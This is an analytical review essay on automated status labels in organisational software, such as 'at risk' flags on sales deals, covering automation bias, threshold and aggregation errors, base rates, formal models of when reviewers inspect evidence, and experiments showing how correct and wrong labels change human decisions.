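# Automated status labels and their effect on human decisions in organisations

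## What an automated status label is and how it reaches a decision

An automated status label is a short category that software writes into a record to sum up a case. For example, a sales system marks a deal "at risk", a project tool turns a schedule red, or a call-centre system puts "negative" beside a customer's name. The reviewer is the person who reads the label and makes or approves the decision. The underlying evidence is the documents, calls, data or events from which the software computed the label. Inspection means opening that evidence and weighing it before deciding, and most systems let a reviewer decide without doing so.

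Such labels are older than machine learning. A spreadsheet rule that colours a cell red is a simple example. Language models have extended them to cases where most of the evidence is what people say or write, and makers of sales software now routinely offer this. According to Oracle's *How do I update the information in the opportunity fields?*, users should seldom need to fill in a deal's fields by hand, because AI agents analyse their communications and suggest updates for approval. The agent described in Microsoft's *Data enrichment agent overview* scans emails between seller and customer for budget, authority, need and timeline, and proposes values for fields that are missing or out of date.

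### One deal, from call to decision

Suppose a salesperson has held three recorded calls with a customer. On the third, the customer's finance director asks twice whether the contract could start next year, and the director's colleague who had pushed for the purchase does not attend. The salesperson leaves the deal's "risk" field empty. Overnight, a language model processes the transcripts and fills in the field with "at risk". In the morning, the sales manager sees the label in a list of forty deals and moves a product specialist from this deal to another.

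The deal is invented, but the system resembles one at the software company Atlassian that Wu (2026) describes in *Split the Labor*. The single "risk" field is a simplification. At Atlassian, one model processes recorded conversations and fills an empty field with the reason a deal ended as it did, while a second model forecasts how open deals will end and raises the risk flags. Combined, they form a chain of evidence, model output, score, threshold, label, screen and decision, and some information is lost at each step.

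The process starts with what somebody recorded, which leaves out some of what happened, such as a chat in a corridor. Atlassian's model receives only text, so it misses tone of voice. It takes in at most 55,000 characters of the conversation being examined, a limit that truncates roughly the longest 5% of conversations. It also receives up to 35,000 characters from each of the two previous conversations, but only summaries and key points from anything earlier.

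For each conversation, the model returns either one category, with a rationale and a pointer to the source, or a value meaning "insufficient evidence". If a customer objects to the price and also wants a missing feature, the model returns only one of these reasons, and the other counts only if the model returns it for another conversation. A fixed rule then combines these outputs into a result for the whole deal, but the result does not show whether any conversation pointed to a different category.

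In the next step, a model produces a numerical score, which can then be divided into categories. Atlassian's second model estimates the probability that a deal will succeed, and separately that it will fail, within 30 and within 90 days. None of these estimates answers the finance director's question. They can also be inaccurate. Wu reports that in one tenth of the cases, the model predicted 2% and the actual rate was 9%. Atlassian therefore uses the scores to rank deals rather than as reliable probabilities.

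A threshold is the value at which the label changes. Atlassian's system flags a deal for review if its score, the 90-day success probability, falls by more than 0.20 from one conversation to the next. A fall of 0.19 therefore goes unflagged, and a manager who sees only the flag cannot tell a fall of 0.21 from a much larger one. In a sample of 200 deals with at least five conversations each, the median gap between a deal's highest and lowest scores was about 0.10, but in a tenth of the deals it was 0.86 or more. Atlassian stores the raw scores, so it can move the threshold without rebuilding the system. Moving it can flag a previously unflagged deal even though nobody has spoken to the customer in the meantime.

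Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that the designers of a machine-learning system must choose a target variable (what the system looks for) and class labels (the categories into which its values fall). People roughly agree on what spam is, but they agree much less on whether a "good employee" is, for example, the one who sells most or the one who is never late. "At risk" is also ambiguous, because a deal might be at risk of collapse, of delay, or of shrinking to half its size, and the status field doesn't show which meaning the designers chose.

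Users can still reach the evidence on screen, but doing so takes extra effort. Outreach's *Deal Agent Overview*, which documents another sales product, describes a sparkle icon beside the deal's name that shows how many fields have an AI-generated insight, with at most one insight per field. The user clicks the icon to open a side pane with the details. This takes little effort for one deal, but someone with forty deals to check before a nine o'clock meeting has a reason to look only at the list.

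Abstention is a label value that means the evidence does not settle the matter, but few screens name it explicitly. According to Outreach's *Deal Agent FAQ*, the software shows no suggestion when confidence is low and leaves the field for manual entry, so an abstention may look the same as a field that nobody has touched. Salesforce's *Agentforce for Sales Pipeline Management Implementation Guide* (2025) has a status of "None" for deals on which the agent made no suggestion, and advises administrators who see it to check whether the deal has any calls, emails or notes for the agent to work from. "None" can therefore mean either that nothing needed changing or that the agent had nothing to read.

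By the time the manager moves the specialist, three conversations have been reduced to a two-word label. If she writes "deprioritised, at risk" in her own notes, anyone who later asks why will find the label given as the reason.

### Prediction, status and recommendation

An "at risk" label on a deal may be a prediction, even though it looks like a description. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, and a recommendation as a suggestion for a specific action or potential decision, such as a candidate to hire. They exclude a sales dashboard that shows total sales, regional averages and trends from the definition of AI because it only presents data.

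The Commission's list of outputs does not include status. A status can be either a description or a prediction, and the two look the same in the status column. "Contract signed" is a description that anyone can check. "At risk" is written in the present tense but is a prediction, because no document in the file can settle whether it is true and only the outcome of the deal will.

Unlike a recommendation, a status label such as "at risk" does not name an action. Two managers may both believe the label, but one may call the customer while the other gives up the deal. An organisation can specify the action with a rule, for instance that deals marked red leave the quarterly forecast. The label then works as a recommendation, or as a decision if the rule runs automatically, because the European Commission regards recommendations that apply automatically as decisions. Sales products can already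 apply suggested changes to records automatically. Salesforce's agent suggests field updates by default, but an administrator can allow it to make them autonomously. Outreach and Microsoft offer a similar setting.

Much of the research on how people use automated advice concerns recommendations and risk scores. A bare status has no agreed action attached, so researchers cannot count how often people complied with it, as they can with a recommendation. A finding that reviewers follow recommendations therefore applies to status fields only after someone has established what counts as following a status.

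Of the four example labels, the rating, the sentiment field and the fraud flag are invented, and the "complete" mark comes from Microsoft's documentation.

- A project tool shows amber when the expected finish slips ten days and red when it slips thirty. If staff typed in the dates, the colour is arithmetic on their entries, and the judgement went into choosing ten and thirty.
- A sentiment field, which states the mood or attitude that software infers from a person's words, voice or face, reads "negative" after a support call. The customer may be angry with the courier. No later event will show whether the label was right, which makes it harder to audit than a forecast.
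- An insurer's system marks a claim "likely fraud". This is a prediction about something that has already happened, and an investigation can test it. The label also comes close to recommending that the insurer hold back the money.
- In Microsoft's *Suggested CRM updates*, the software marks a suggestion as complete once the user has updated the record with it. "Complete" means that the update took place. It carries no information on whether the new value is correct or whether the user compared it with the email.

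Salesforce's "Updated" status is similar to the "complete" mark. It means that a user accepted the suggestion, but in the guide "user" includes both humans and agents, so a manager cannot tell from the label whether a person ever looked at the suggestion.

### Errors, overrides and the trail behind a decision

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight, relative to other available evidence, than its reliability warrants. The older formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in full in the 2024 hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*, describes the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. The two definitions describe different failures. Mosier's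 fits a manager who never opens the calls. The later one is a better fit for a manager who listens to all three, hears an eager customer and still goes with "at risk", although anyone checking a log of her clicks would think she had been diligent.

The bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong label, as when the manager pulls the specialist from a healthy deal. An omission error is missing a problem because no label flagged it, as when she overlooks a troubled deal whose field is blank. An override is a decision that goes against the label, and it can be right or wrong. Agreeing with a label doesn't prove bias, because a label that is usually right deserves some weight.

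Labels can also help. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. The aid caused omission errors that people working without it did not make, but it modestly improved performance on the events where it did not err. Removing the labels would therefore also remove this benefit.

People go along with wrong outputs partly because correcting them takes effort. In a randomised experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct wrong ones when correcting took extra work or when they thought well of AI. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that office reviewers may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp an output, and that following the computer can reduce their own share of the responsibility. An annotation task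 differs greatly from a sales meeting, and the idea of automation bias came from aviation and healthcare, where an aid often calls for immediate action, while a status field may sit unread in a list for weeks. The effect of effort is most likely to carry over, since checking the side pane and the transcript also takes effort.

The EU's AI Act refers to automation bias by name. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of this bias, and to disregard, override or reverse an output. Reviewers can make little use of that power unless they have some way to see what the output is based on.

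Provenance is the record of which sources, software version and settings produced a label. Atlassian's system keeps much of this record. It writes only into empty fields, marks each value as machine-generated, links it to the supporting conversations and stores the model version with each forecast. Traceability is the broader ability to follow a decision back through the label to its evidence and to the people responsible. That path breaks if the manager never notes that she relied on the label, or if the next night's run replaces "at risk" with another value and nobody kept the one she saw. An organisation can therefore have complete provenance for a label and still be unable to explain a decision based on it.

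### How often a flag is right

How much weight a label deserves depends on how common the problem is, which people tend to overlook. In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 customer accounts, and 5% of them are at risk. Its software flags 80% of the at-risk accounts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Truly at risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
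| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 are right, or 30%. In general, if $p$ is the share of accounts at risk, $s$ the share of those that the software catches and $f$ the share of healthy accounts that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

Healthy accounts outnumber the others nineteen to one, so even with a high catch rate, a small error rate among the healthy accounts produces more wrong flags than right ones. The software is still correct on 895 of 1,000 accounts, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as 89.5% accuracy, although software that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

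The flag is still useful, because a flagged account has a 30% chance of being at risk, six times the 5% chance for an account picked at random. That is an excellent reason to open the file, but treating the flag as a verdict would be wrong seven times in ten. A reviewer who acts on every flag without opening the file, and on nothing else, makes 95 commission errors and 10 omission errors. If she inspects all the flagged accounts and judges them correctly, she avoids the commission errors but still makes the 10 omission errors. Those 10 accounts are among the 865 unflagged ones, so she would have to open about 87 unflagged files to find each one.

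Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the accounts at risk and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. The company then gets 68 flags, of which 30 (44%) are right, and it misses 20 accounts instead of 10. The base rate matters just as much. With the original catch and error rates, 7% of flags would be right if 1% of accounts were at risk, and 67% if 20% were. The 5% base rate in this example is invented but close to a real one. Wu puts the share of Atlassian's deals that fail within 90 days at 6.4%, and with that base rate, the original invented catch and error rates would make 35% of flags right.

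The harm from the 95 false flags depends on how reviewers use them. The first question is whether the label changes the decision the same person would have made without it. The second is whether the reviewer relies on the label instead of inspecting the evidence. The third is whether anyone can later trace the decision to its evidence and to a person who answers for it. The answers can differ, since a label may improve decisions even if nobody opens a file, and a reviewer may read everything but leave no record of her reasons. Atlassian has built much of what tracing requires, but Wu reports no study of how the outputs affect people's decisions, and does not claim that anyone uses the links or treats a flag as evidence rather than a verdict.

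## Formal models of what a label leaves out and when a reader stops at it

A formal model works out what follows from stated assumptions. It can show how much a label leaves out and when a sensible person would rely on it without opening the file, but not what managers do with labels. Knowing when that choice is sensible matters for interpreting all the later evidence, because a reviewer who never opens a file may be biased or may be making a reasonable choice, and an observer can't tell which from the behaviour alone.

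### What a threshold throws away

Suppose software estimates each deal's chance of failing and marks a deal "at risk" above 30%. Of the hundred deals with this label, sixty have a 35% chance of failing, thirty have a 50% chance and ten have a 90% chance. A manager who sees only the label can do no better than assume the average, 45%, for each. If sending a senior negotiator is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is above 60%, she should send one to each of the ten deals at 90%, but she sends none because she assumes 45% for every deal. If it is worthwhile above 40%, she sends one to all hundred deals, and the sixty trips to deals at 35% are wasted.

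A reader who uses information correctly never does worse with the score than with the label, because she can work out the label from the score and also has the detail the label leaves out.

The best threshold also depends on whether a person will read the result. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who gets advice from software and has information the software lacks. In the paper's simplest example, the person and the software each receive a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. If missing a bad outcome does three times as much harm as a false alarm, software that acts alone should raise the alarm when its number is above 0.25. Software that advises a person should use a threshold of 0.5, however harmful each error is, because that threshold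 gives her the most information and she can weigh the harms herself. A company that tunes a threshold for automatic action and then shows the resulting label to a manager is probably using the wrong threshold.

### Count-scale drift

Some labels combine results from several sources, and the combining can hide more than the threshold does. Atlassian adds up results from separate conversations to label why a deal ended, using weights that Wu reports. A reason found in a long conversation counts 1.0 if the model supports it with a grounded rationale and 0.3 if it doesn't. Most reasons found in short conversations count 0. The label appears once a reason's total reaches 1.0, so one long conversation with a grounded rationale is enough, whether it is the only conversation or one of 25, the most that the system reads. Atlassian chose the weights by hand and never fitted them to outcomes.

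The rule counts the conversations that point to a reason and ignores the rest. Wu calls the result count-scale drift. For example, suppose that price is the true reason in 20% of deals. The model returns "price" for 90% of conversations when price is the true reason and for 20% when it isn't. The odds on price start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each conversation that comes back as "price" multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, which means dividing by 8.

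Now suppose that the system shows the label once two conversations have come back as "price".

| Conversations read | Came back as "price" | Odds on price | Probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 5.06 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Wu works out the cases with three and six conversations, and the other two rows follow from the same formula. All four deals get the same label, although price is almost certainly not the reason in the last one. Following the links to the supporting conversations may not help, because in every row they lead to two conversations about price. In the case with six conversations, a reviewer learns of the other four only if she looks at the full list.

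In general, let $\pi$ be the prior probability of a label, $\alpha$ the chance that the model returns it when it is true and $\beta$ the chance that it returns it when it is false. If $k$ of $n$ conversations come back with the label, then

$$\log\text{-odds} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + k\log\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (n-k)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

The last term is negative and grows in magnitude with every further conversation that does not support the label. Under a rule that fixes $k$ and ignores $n$, the evidence required for the label therefore weakens as the number of conversations rises. A more reliable model makes this worse, because a conversation it leaves unlabelled is stronger evidence against the label. With rates of 95% and 5%, each such conversation divides the odds by 19 instead of 8.

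The formula depends on three assumptions. The model must check every conversation for every reason, so that not returning "price" is evidence that price was not the true reason. The error rates must be the same for all conversations. The errors must be independent of one another given the true reason.

Atlassian's system violates the last assumption by design, because the model receives summaries of earlier conversations when it reads a later one. Wu proposes a discount for such dependence. If all the conversations belong to one group with a correlation of 0.5, the discount changes 0.39 to about 0.28 and 0.001 to about 0.05. This reduces the gap from a factor of 300 to a factor of five or six, so the drift has the same direction but is much smaller than in the original example.

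Unequal error rates cause a different problem. Wu considers three grades of conversation with rates of 55% and 35%, 75% and 25%, and 95% and 5%, and gives them hand-set weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. Four conversations of the poorest grade total 1.2 and produce a label, while three of the middle grade total 0.9 and do not. If no other conversations exist, the four poorest-grade conversations multiply the odds by about 6, and the three middle-grade ones multiply them by 27. The deal with the weaker evidence therefore gets the label, and moving the threshold cannot correct their order.

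Wu derives a repair that uses the formula itself. The system starts with the prior log-odds, adds a positive term for each conversation that supports the label and a negative term for each that does not, and compares the resulting probability with one fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first row of the table would get the label. The system could also abstain when the probability falls in a middle band. Somebody must estimate the error rates from cases with known answers, and re-estimate them whenever the model or its prompt changes. When a reason is rare, there may be too few such cases to give stable rates.

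Wu derived the drift mathematically but has not measured it in use. Atlassian still runs the old rule, and none of Wu's experiments compares it with the repaired one. Testing for the drift would be easy because the system already stores the results for each conversation. If the drift matters in practice, labels should be right less often on deals with many conversations than on deals with few, after adjusting for how common each reason is at each number of conversations. Wu accepts that if accuracy did not change with the number of conversations, the mathematical result would be valid but irrelevant to Atlassian's deals.

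The drift affects the label for why a deal ended but not the risk flags, which are not produced by adding up votes. The same arithmetic applies to fraud and security systems that add points for each warning sign, if they run every check on every case. It does not necessarily apply to a tool that searches for relevant passages, because a passage the tool never retrieved provides no information.

### When opening the file pays

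Opening a file costs time, and it changes the decision only if the label is wrong and the reviewer notices. A reviewer who weighs her own costs therefore opens the file when

$$e \times d \times L > k,$$

where $e$ is the chance that the label is wrong, $d$ is the chance that inspection catches the mistake, $L$ is the loss to her if a wrong decision goes through, and $k$ is the cost of looking.

Suppose that looking costs 10, a wrong decision costs her 200, and inspection catches 80% of wrong labels.

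| Label error | Loss to reviewer | Expected saving from looking | Opens the file? | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 10% | 200 | 16 | Yes | 2% |
| 5% | 200 | 8 | No | 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 8 | No | 10% |

In the first row, looking saves the reader 16 on average and costs 10, so she looks, and only a fifth of the wrong labels lead to wrong decisions. When the vendor halves the error rate, looking saves her only 8, so she stops, and every wrong label leads to a wrong decision. Wrong decisions become two and a half times as common, even though the label is wrong half as often. She stops looking once the error rate falls below 6.25%, and the vendor would have to reduce it to 2% for her decisions to be as good as they were with the old label.

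In the third row the label is as poor as it was at the start, but the reviewer now bears only half the blame, perhaps because she can hold the vendor partly responsible. She stops looking, so the share of wrong decisions rises from 2% to 10%. The same happens if she bears all the blame but believes the label is wrong 5% of the time when it is actually wrong 10% of the time.

The rule also predicts which accounts a reviewer opens. In the earlier example of 1,000 customer accounts, 70% of the flags were wrong, but only about 1% of the unflagged accounts were at risk. With the costs above, opening a flagged account saves about 113 and opening an unflagged one saves less than 2. A reviewer who follows the rule therefore opens all the flagged accounts and none of the others. She would have reason to open the unflagged accounts only if the loss from a missed account exceeded about 1,080.

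Reviewers do not know these quantities exactly, but the rule requires only that they respond to them in roughly the right direction. They do not have to multiply the numbers before clicking on a link.

### Effort, authority and blame

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) contains a fuller version of this rule. In its model, a worker chooses whether to do a task herself or hand it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's output. The "verification surplus" is the expected gain from catching and redoing the AI's mistakes minus the effort of checking. It has the same parts as the rule above, except that the effort can vary and a worker who redoes the task may also fail. For a status label, doing the task means reading the calls and judging the deal without the label.

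Huang and colleagues use example values to show how a better AI can lower quality. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure. One such worker is bad at spotting the AI's errors and would save effort worth 1 by handing the task over. Doing so would lose her 1.4 in expected results, so she does the task herself. If the AI improves to 70%, handing over loses her only 0.7. She now hands the task over without checking, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. She is better off by her own reckoning, but the institution is worse off because it cares more about success than she does and less about her effort.

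The switch is abrupt because this worker hands over either the whole task or none of it. Once she has handed it over, she can reduce her checking gradually, so the abrupt change in the simpler rule comes partly from treating inspection as all or nothing. Huang and colleagues also find that modest training can backfire, because a worker who becomes slightly better at catching errors may start relying on the AI while she still misses too many. These effects can all occur without any psychological bias.

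They show how to fit the model to data from a study of chest X-rays, but they do not test the model. One clinician read 38 cases. Working alone, she matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 cases, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI, she did so in 15 and spent about a third less time per case. In the model's terms, she caught only 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician and a difference of two cases prove very little, but the pattern fits the model.

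A firm that wants people to keep checking as its labels improve has to make each caught error worth more to them. In the simple rule above, the loss to the reviewer must exceed $k/(e \times d)$, which is 125 at a 10% error rate, 250 at 5% and 1,250 at 1%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed for consistent oversight also rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

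*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that decides in advance whether an employee or an AI will make the final choice among several projects. Nobody knows at first which projects are good. The employee can find out by making an effort, and the AI finds out with probability $E$ at no extra cost. The employee and the firm prefer somewhat different projects.

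The employee's effort matters only when it changes the outcome. If the AI has the final say, her knowledge counts only when the AI has found nothing. If she has the final say, it always counts, but she can fall back on the AI's choice. With a simple cost function, her chance of finding out is $1-E$ when the AI decides and $1-\beta E$ when she decides, where $E$ is the AI's chance of finding out and $\beta$ is the share of her best payoff that she gets from the AI's choice. For $E=0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, her chances are 50% and 70%. Both fall as the AI improves, a danger that Athey and colleagues describe as people who "fall asleep at the wheel".

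The firm can lose more from this than it gains from the AI. Suppose the employee's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the firm as its own favourite. Without the AI, she puts in full effort and the firm gets 0.80. With the AI at $E=0.5$, it gets 0.71 if she decides and 0.70 if the AI does. The AI has to reach 75% before the firm gains from using it. The firm may therefore prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose choices the employee dislikes, because she then works harder to avoid them. These results depend on effort responding strongly to incentives. The firm in the model also pays nothing for that effort, which makes the AI look worse than it would to a firm that pays by the hour.

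If a forecast automatically excludes deals marked red, the manager is in the same position as the employee in the model whose AI makes the decision. The model predicts that she will read less than a manager who sees the same colour but has no such rule. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters tests the more basic prediction that people put in less effort as the AI gets better.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask who should pay when a decision that relied on an AI harms someone else. In their model, the user increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it saves. The saving is her share of the liability multiplied by the probability she assigns to the prediction being wrong, the probability that her effort would reveal a reason to hold back, and the damage. Her effort therefore rises with her share of the liability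 and falls with her estimate of the AI's accuracy. If that estimate is correct, the best rule makes her fully liable. The manufacturer still has a reason to build a good product, because she pays more for one that exposes her to less risk.

If she overestimates the AI, she makes too little effort even when she bears full liability. Moving some of the liability to the manufacturer directly reduces her effort further. It can increase her effort only indirectly, by leading the manufacturer to build a less accurate AI.

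The model fits a firm that buys software better than an employee who reads its labels. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that both sides can pay any damages, whereas a sales manager does not reimburse her employer for a lost contract. In the model, the user's effort uncovers something the AI does not know, such as whether a patient would benefit from treatment, but does not check the prediction. The decision after an unfavourable prediction is fixed in advance, so the user makes an effort only after a favourable one. A reviewer who treats "likely fraud" as final and examines only the claims that the system clears would fit that assumption, but the model is not evidence that reviewers behave this way.

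### When disagreeing costs more than being wrong

All of these models assume that a reviewer who has seen convincing evidence acts on it. McLaughlin and Spiess drop that assumption. In their model, the decision-maker suffers an extra loss when she goes against the recommendation and is wrong. If a patient turns out to be ill, a doctor who skipped a test that the software advised may face more trouble than one who had only her own judgement to go on. The extra loss may also be purely psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure both from the recommended action.

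Suppose that a manager must decide whether to keep a specialist on a deal. Keeping him on a deal that fails costs 100, and so does withdrawing him from one that would have succeeded. She should keep him if the chance of failure is 50% or less. Now the deal carries an "at risk" label, and if she keeps him and the deal fails, she suffers another 100 for having ignored the warning. Her cut-off falls to

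$$\frac{100}{100+100+100} = 33\%.$$

She withdraws the specialist even if she has listened to every call, taken the label into account and put the chance of failure at 40%. Her estimate is the right one to act on, but the label has changed the consequences she faces for a mistake. Requiring her to open the file would not help, because she has already done so.

The firm loses from this, because the label keeps the manager from acting on what only the manager knows. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none at all. Without the extra loss, a recommendation that people interpret correctly can never do harm. McLaughlin and Spiess also expect the extra loss to be lopsided. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may be blamed for the next crime, but nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done. Similarly, nobody sees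 the contract that an abandoned customer would have signed. Labels that warn should therefore influence decisions more than labels that reassure.

Two remedies follow from the model. The software can give the distorting recommendation less often, or it can add a neutral "don't know" value, which carries information and also removes the decision-maker's extra loss in the doubtful cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some set of rules with this third value does at least as well as either the person or the software alone. They also show that hiding a middling risk score can improve decisions, even though it removes information. The earlier point about thresholds, that a full score is at least as good as a label, therefore holds for a reader who only learns from the score, but not always for one who fears contradicting it.

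The model needs a recommended action, and a bare status doesn't give one. However, McLaughlin and Spiess allow for implicit recommendations, as when a doctor takes a high risk score as advice to test. "At risk" can also act as an implicit recommendation if a superior is likely to ask later why the manager carried on with a deal marked red. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the consequences of the extra loss without estimating its size, but they cite Albright's study of bail decisions, in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

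### The case for stopping at the label

Leaving the file closed can be the right choice for the organisation as well as for the reviewer. In the example with a looking cost of 10, suppose that the 200 she loses from a wrong decision is the whole loss to everybody. With the old label and inspection, each decision costs an average of 14, made up of 10 for looking and 4 for remaining mistakes. With the better label, the average is 12 with inspection and 10 without. The firm makes more wrong decisions than before but is still better off, because it no longer pays for checks that usually find nothing.

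The case for stopping at the label is stronger if reviewers also reject correct labels. Suppose that the label is wrong 5% of the time, and that a reviewer who opens the file catches 80% of those errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct labels. Her final error rate is 5.75%, which is worse than the label's even before counting her time. Whether reviewers or labels are more accurate varies by task and has to be measured, but a rule that everyone must open every file assumes that reviewers are always more accurate.

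The argument fails when the reviewer's loss is smaller than the total loss. Suppose a wrong decision costs her 200 but costs the firm and its customers 1,000. The old label with inspection then costs 30 per decision, the better label without inspection costs 50, and the better label with inspection would cost 20. At any error rate between 1.25% and 6.25%, the reviewer has no reason to open the file, although the firm wants her to. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that if workers and institutions valued results and effort in the same way, access to an AI could not make the institution worse off, because a worker could always carry on as before.

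It also fails if nobody knows the error rate. A reviewer who stopped checking when the label was 95% accurate will not notice when a new product line or a changed prompt reduces its accuracy to 80%, so her choice stays reasonable only while someone else keeps measuring it.

This is a particular difficulty for sentiment fields, which no later event can prove right or wrong. The reviewer is unlikely to suffer for a mistake that nobody can discover, so her expected loss is close to zero. The rule therefore predicts that she will almost never listen to the recording, whether the label is right 95% or 60% of the time.

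### What observers should see if the models are right

| Model | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Count-scale drift (Wu) | Labels that draw on many sources are right less often than labels that draw on few | The same accuracy at every number of sources, after allowing for how common the label is |
| Inspection rule (Huang and colleagues) | Reviewers check less as labels improve, and those who are bad at spotting errors can end up with worse decisions | Checking that does not respond to the error rate or to the cost of looking |
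| Decision authority (Athey and colleagues) | Reviewers put in less effort when the label triggers the action | Equal effort whoever has the final say |
| Liability (Obidzinski and Oytana) | Reviewers put in less effort as their share of the blame falls | Equal effort at different shares of the blame |
| Costly disagreement (McLaughlin and Spiess) | Reviewers follow a label against evidence they have read, mainly where a failed override brings trouble | Overrides that depend only on the evidence, whatever the penalty |

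A low rate of opened files is consistent with several of these models and also with automation bias. To distinguish between them, a study has to vary a factor such as the error rate, the effort of opening a file or the penalty for a mistake, and measure whether reviewers change how often they open files. If they still ignore the files when the penalty rises and opening a file becomes easy, that is evidence against the rational account.

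Studies of accountability need to distinguish between two penalties. If a firm investigates every bad outcome, its reviewers have a reason to open the file, but if it investigates only bad outcomes that follow an override, they have a reason to agree with the label whatever the file contains. Many firms probably do some of both, so their reviewers may both read more and disagree less.

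## Controlled experiments with right and wrong labels

An experimenter can test whether a label changes decisions by giving people the same cases with a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The experimenter randomly assigns who sees which version, so a systematic difference between the groups' decisions must come from the label. The rate at which people agree with a label doesn't measure its effect, because they would have made many of the same decisions without it. If 70% of reviewers would refuse a loan without a label and 80% refuse it when they see "high risk", the agreement rate is 80%, but the label raised the refusal rate by only 10 percentage points.

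Let $g$ be the accuracy that reviewers gain from a correct label and $h$ the accuracy that they lose from a wrong one, both compared with no label. If a share $q$ of the labels is correct, the overall change in accuracy is

$$qg-(1-q)h,$$

so labels help when $q > h/(g+h)$. For example, if reviewers are right 70% of the time on their own, 85% with a correct label and 50% with a wrong one, then $g$ is 15 points and $h$ is 20, and the labels must be right more than 57% of the time to be useful. In many experiments the researcher picks $q$. A finding that "AI improved accuracy" therefore depends partly on how many wrong labels the researcher put in, while $g$ and $h$ show more directly how much influence the labels had.

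### Wrong labels in office work

Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, used this design at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Their participants were technical experts whose job is to decide whether a document contains classified information. In the first experiment, 14 of them read 24 excerpts about a weapon system, each around ten lines long. Half the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. The suggestions looked much like status labels, with red text for "classified" and green for "unclassified".

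The experts were better at telling classified excerpts from unclassified ones with correct suggestions than with none, and worse with wrong suggestions. The clearest harm came when a machine-learning model wrongly marked a classified excerpt as unclassified, which reduced accuracy by 25%. Sandia withholds the underlying accuracy figures for security reasons. The 16 classified excerpts were spread over seven conditions, so each expert saw only about two with this error, and the 25% estimate is based on roughly 28 decisions.

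The experts took longer to clear a harmless excerpt when it was wrongly labelled "classified", probably because they read it again closely. In an office, people would easily notice the delay from a false alarm, but they may never learn of a secret that was cleared under a green label.

In the second experiment, seven experts read whole documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they took by 42%. Wrong suggestions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but the uncertainty ranged from an 85% fall to a 113% rise, so the experiment cannot rule out a large effect in either direction. The experts were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" label than when they rightly rejected one. If that holds elsewhere, a firm that rechecks only the decisions its reviewers felt unsure about will miss labelling errors.

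Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied hiring, where a wrong label is harder to define, in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each choice. The 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The candidates were equally qualified men whose names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time.

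The candidates' equal qualifications make the effect of the AI easy to see, but probably also make it larger than it would be in a real shortlist. Someone who cannot separate two candidates loses nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker. No single choice was a mistake, so the bias appears only when somebody adds the choices up. Bias in sentiment fields is hard to see for the same reason. A manager who sees "negative" beside one customer cannot tell that the software marks customers with a certain accent as negative too often. She would have to compare groups of customers to find out.

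### Better labels and less attention

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when they have a better AI. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applicants for a software job purely on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international test of adult skills. The screen showed the applicant's name, and the recruiter had to click buttons to open sections of the CV. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to status fields, where people also have to click to see the evidence.

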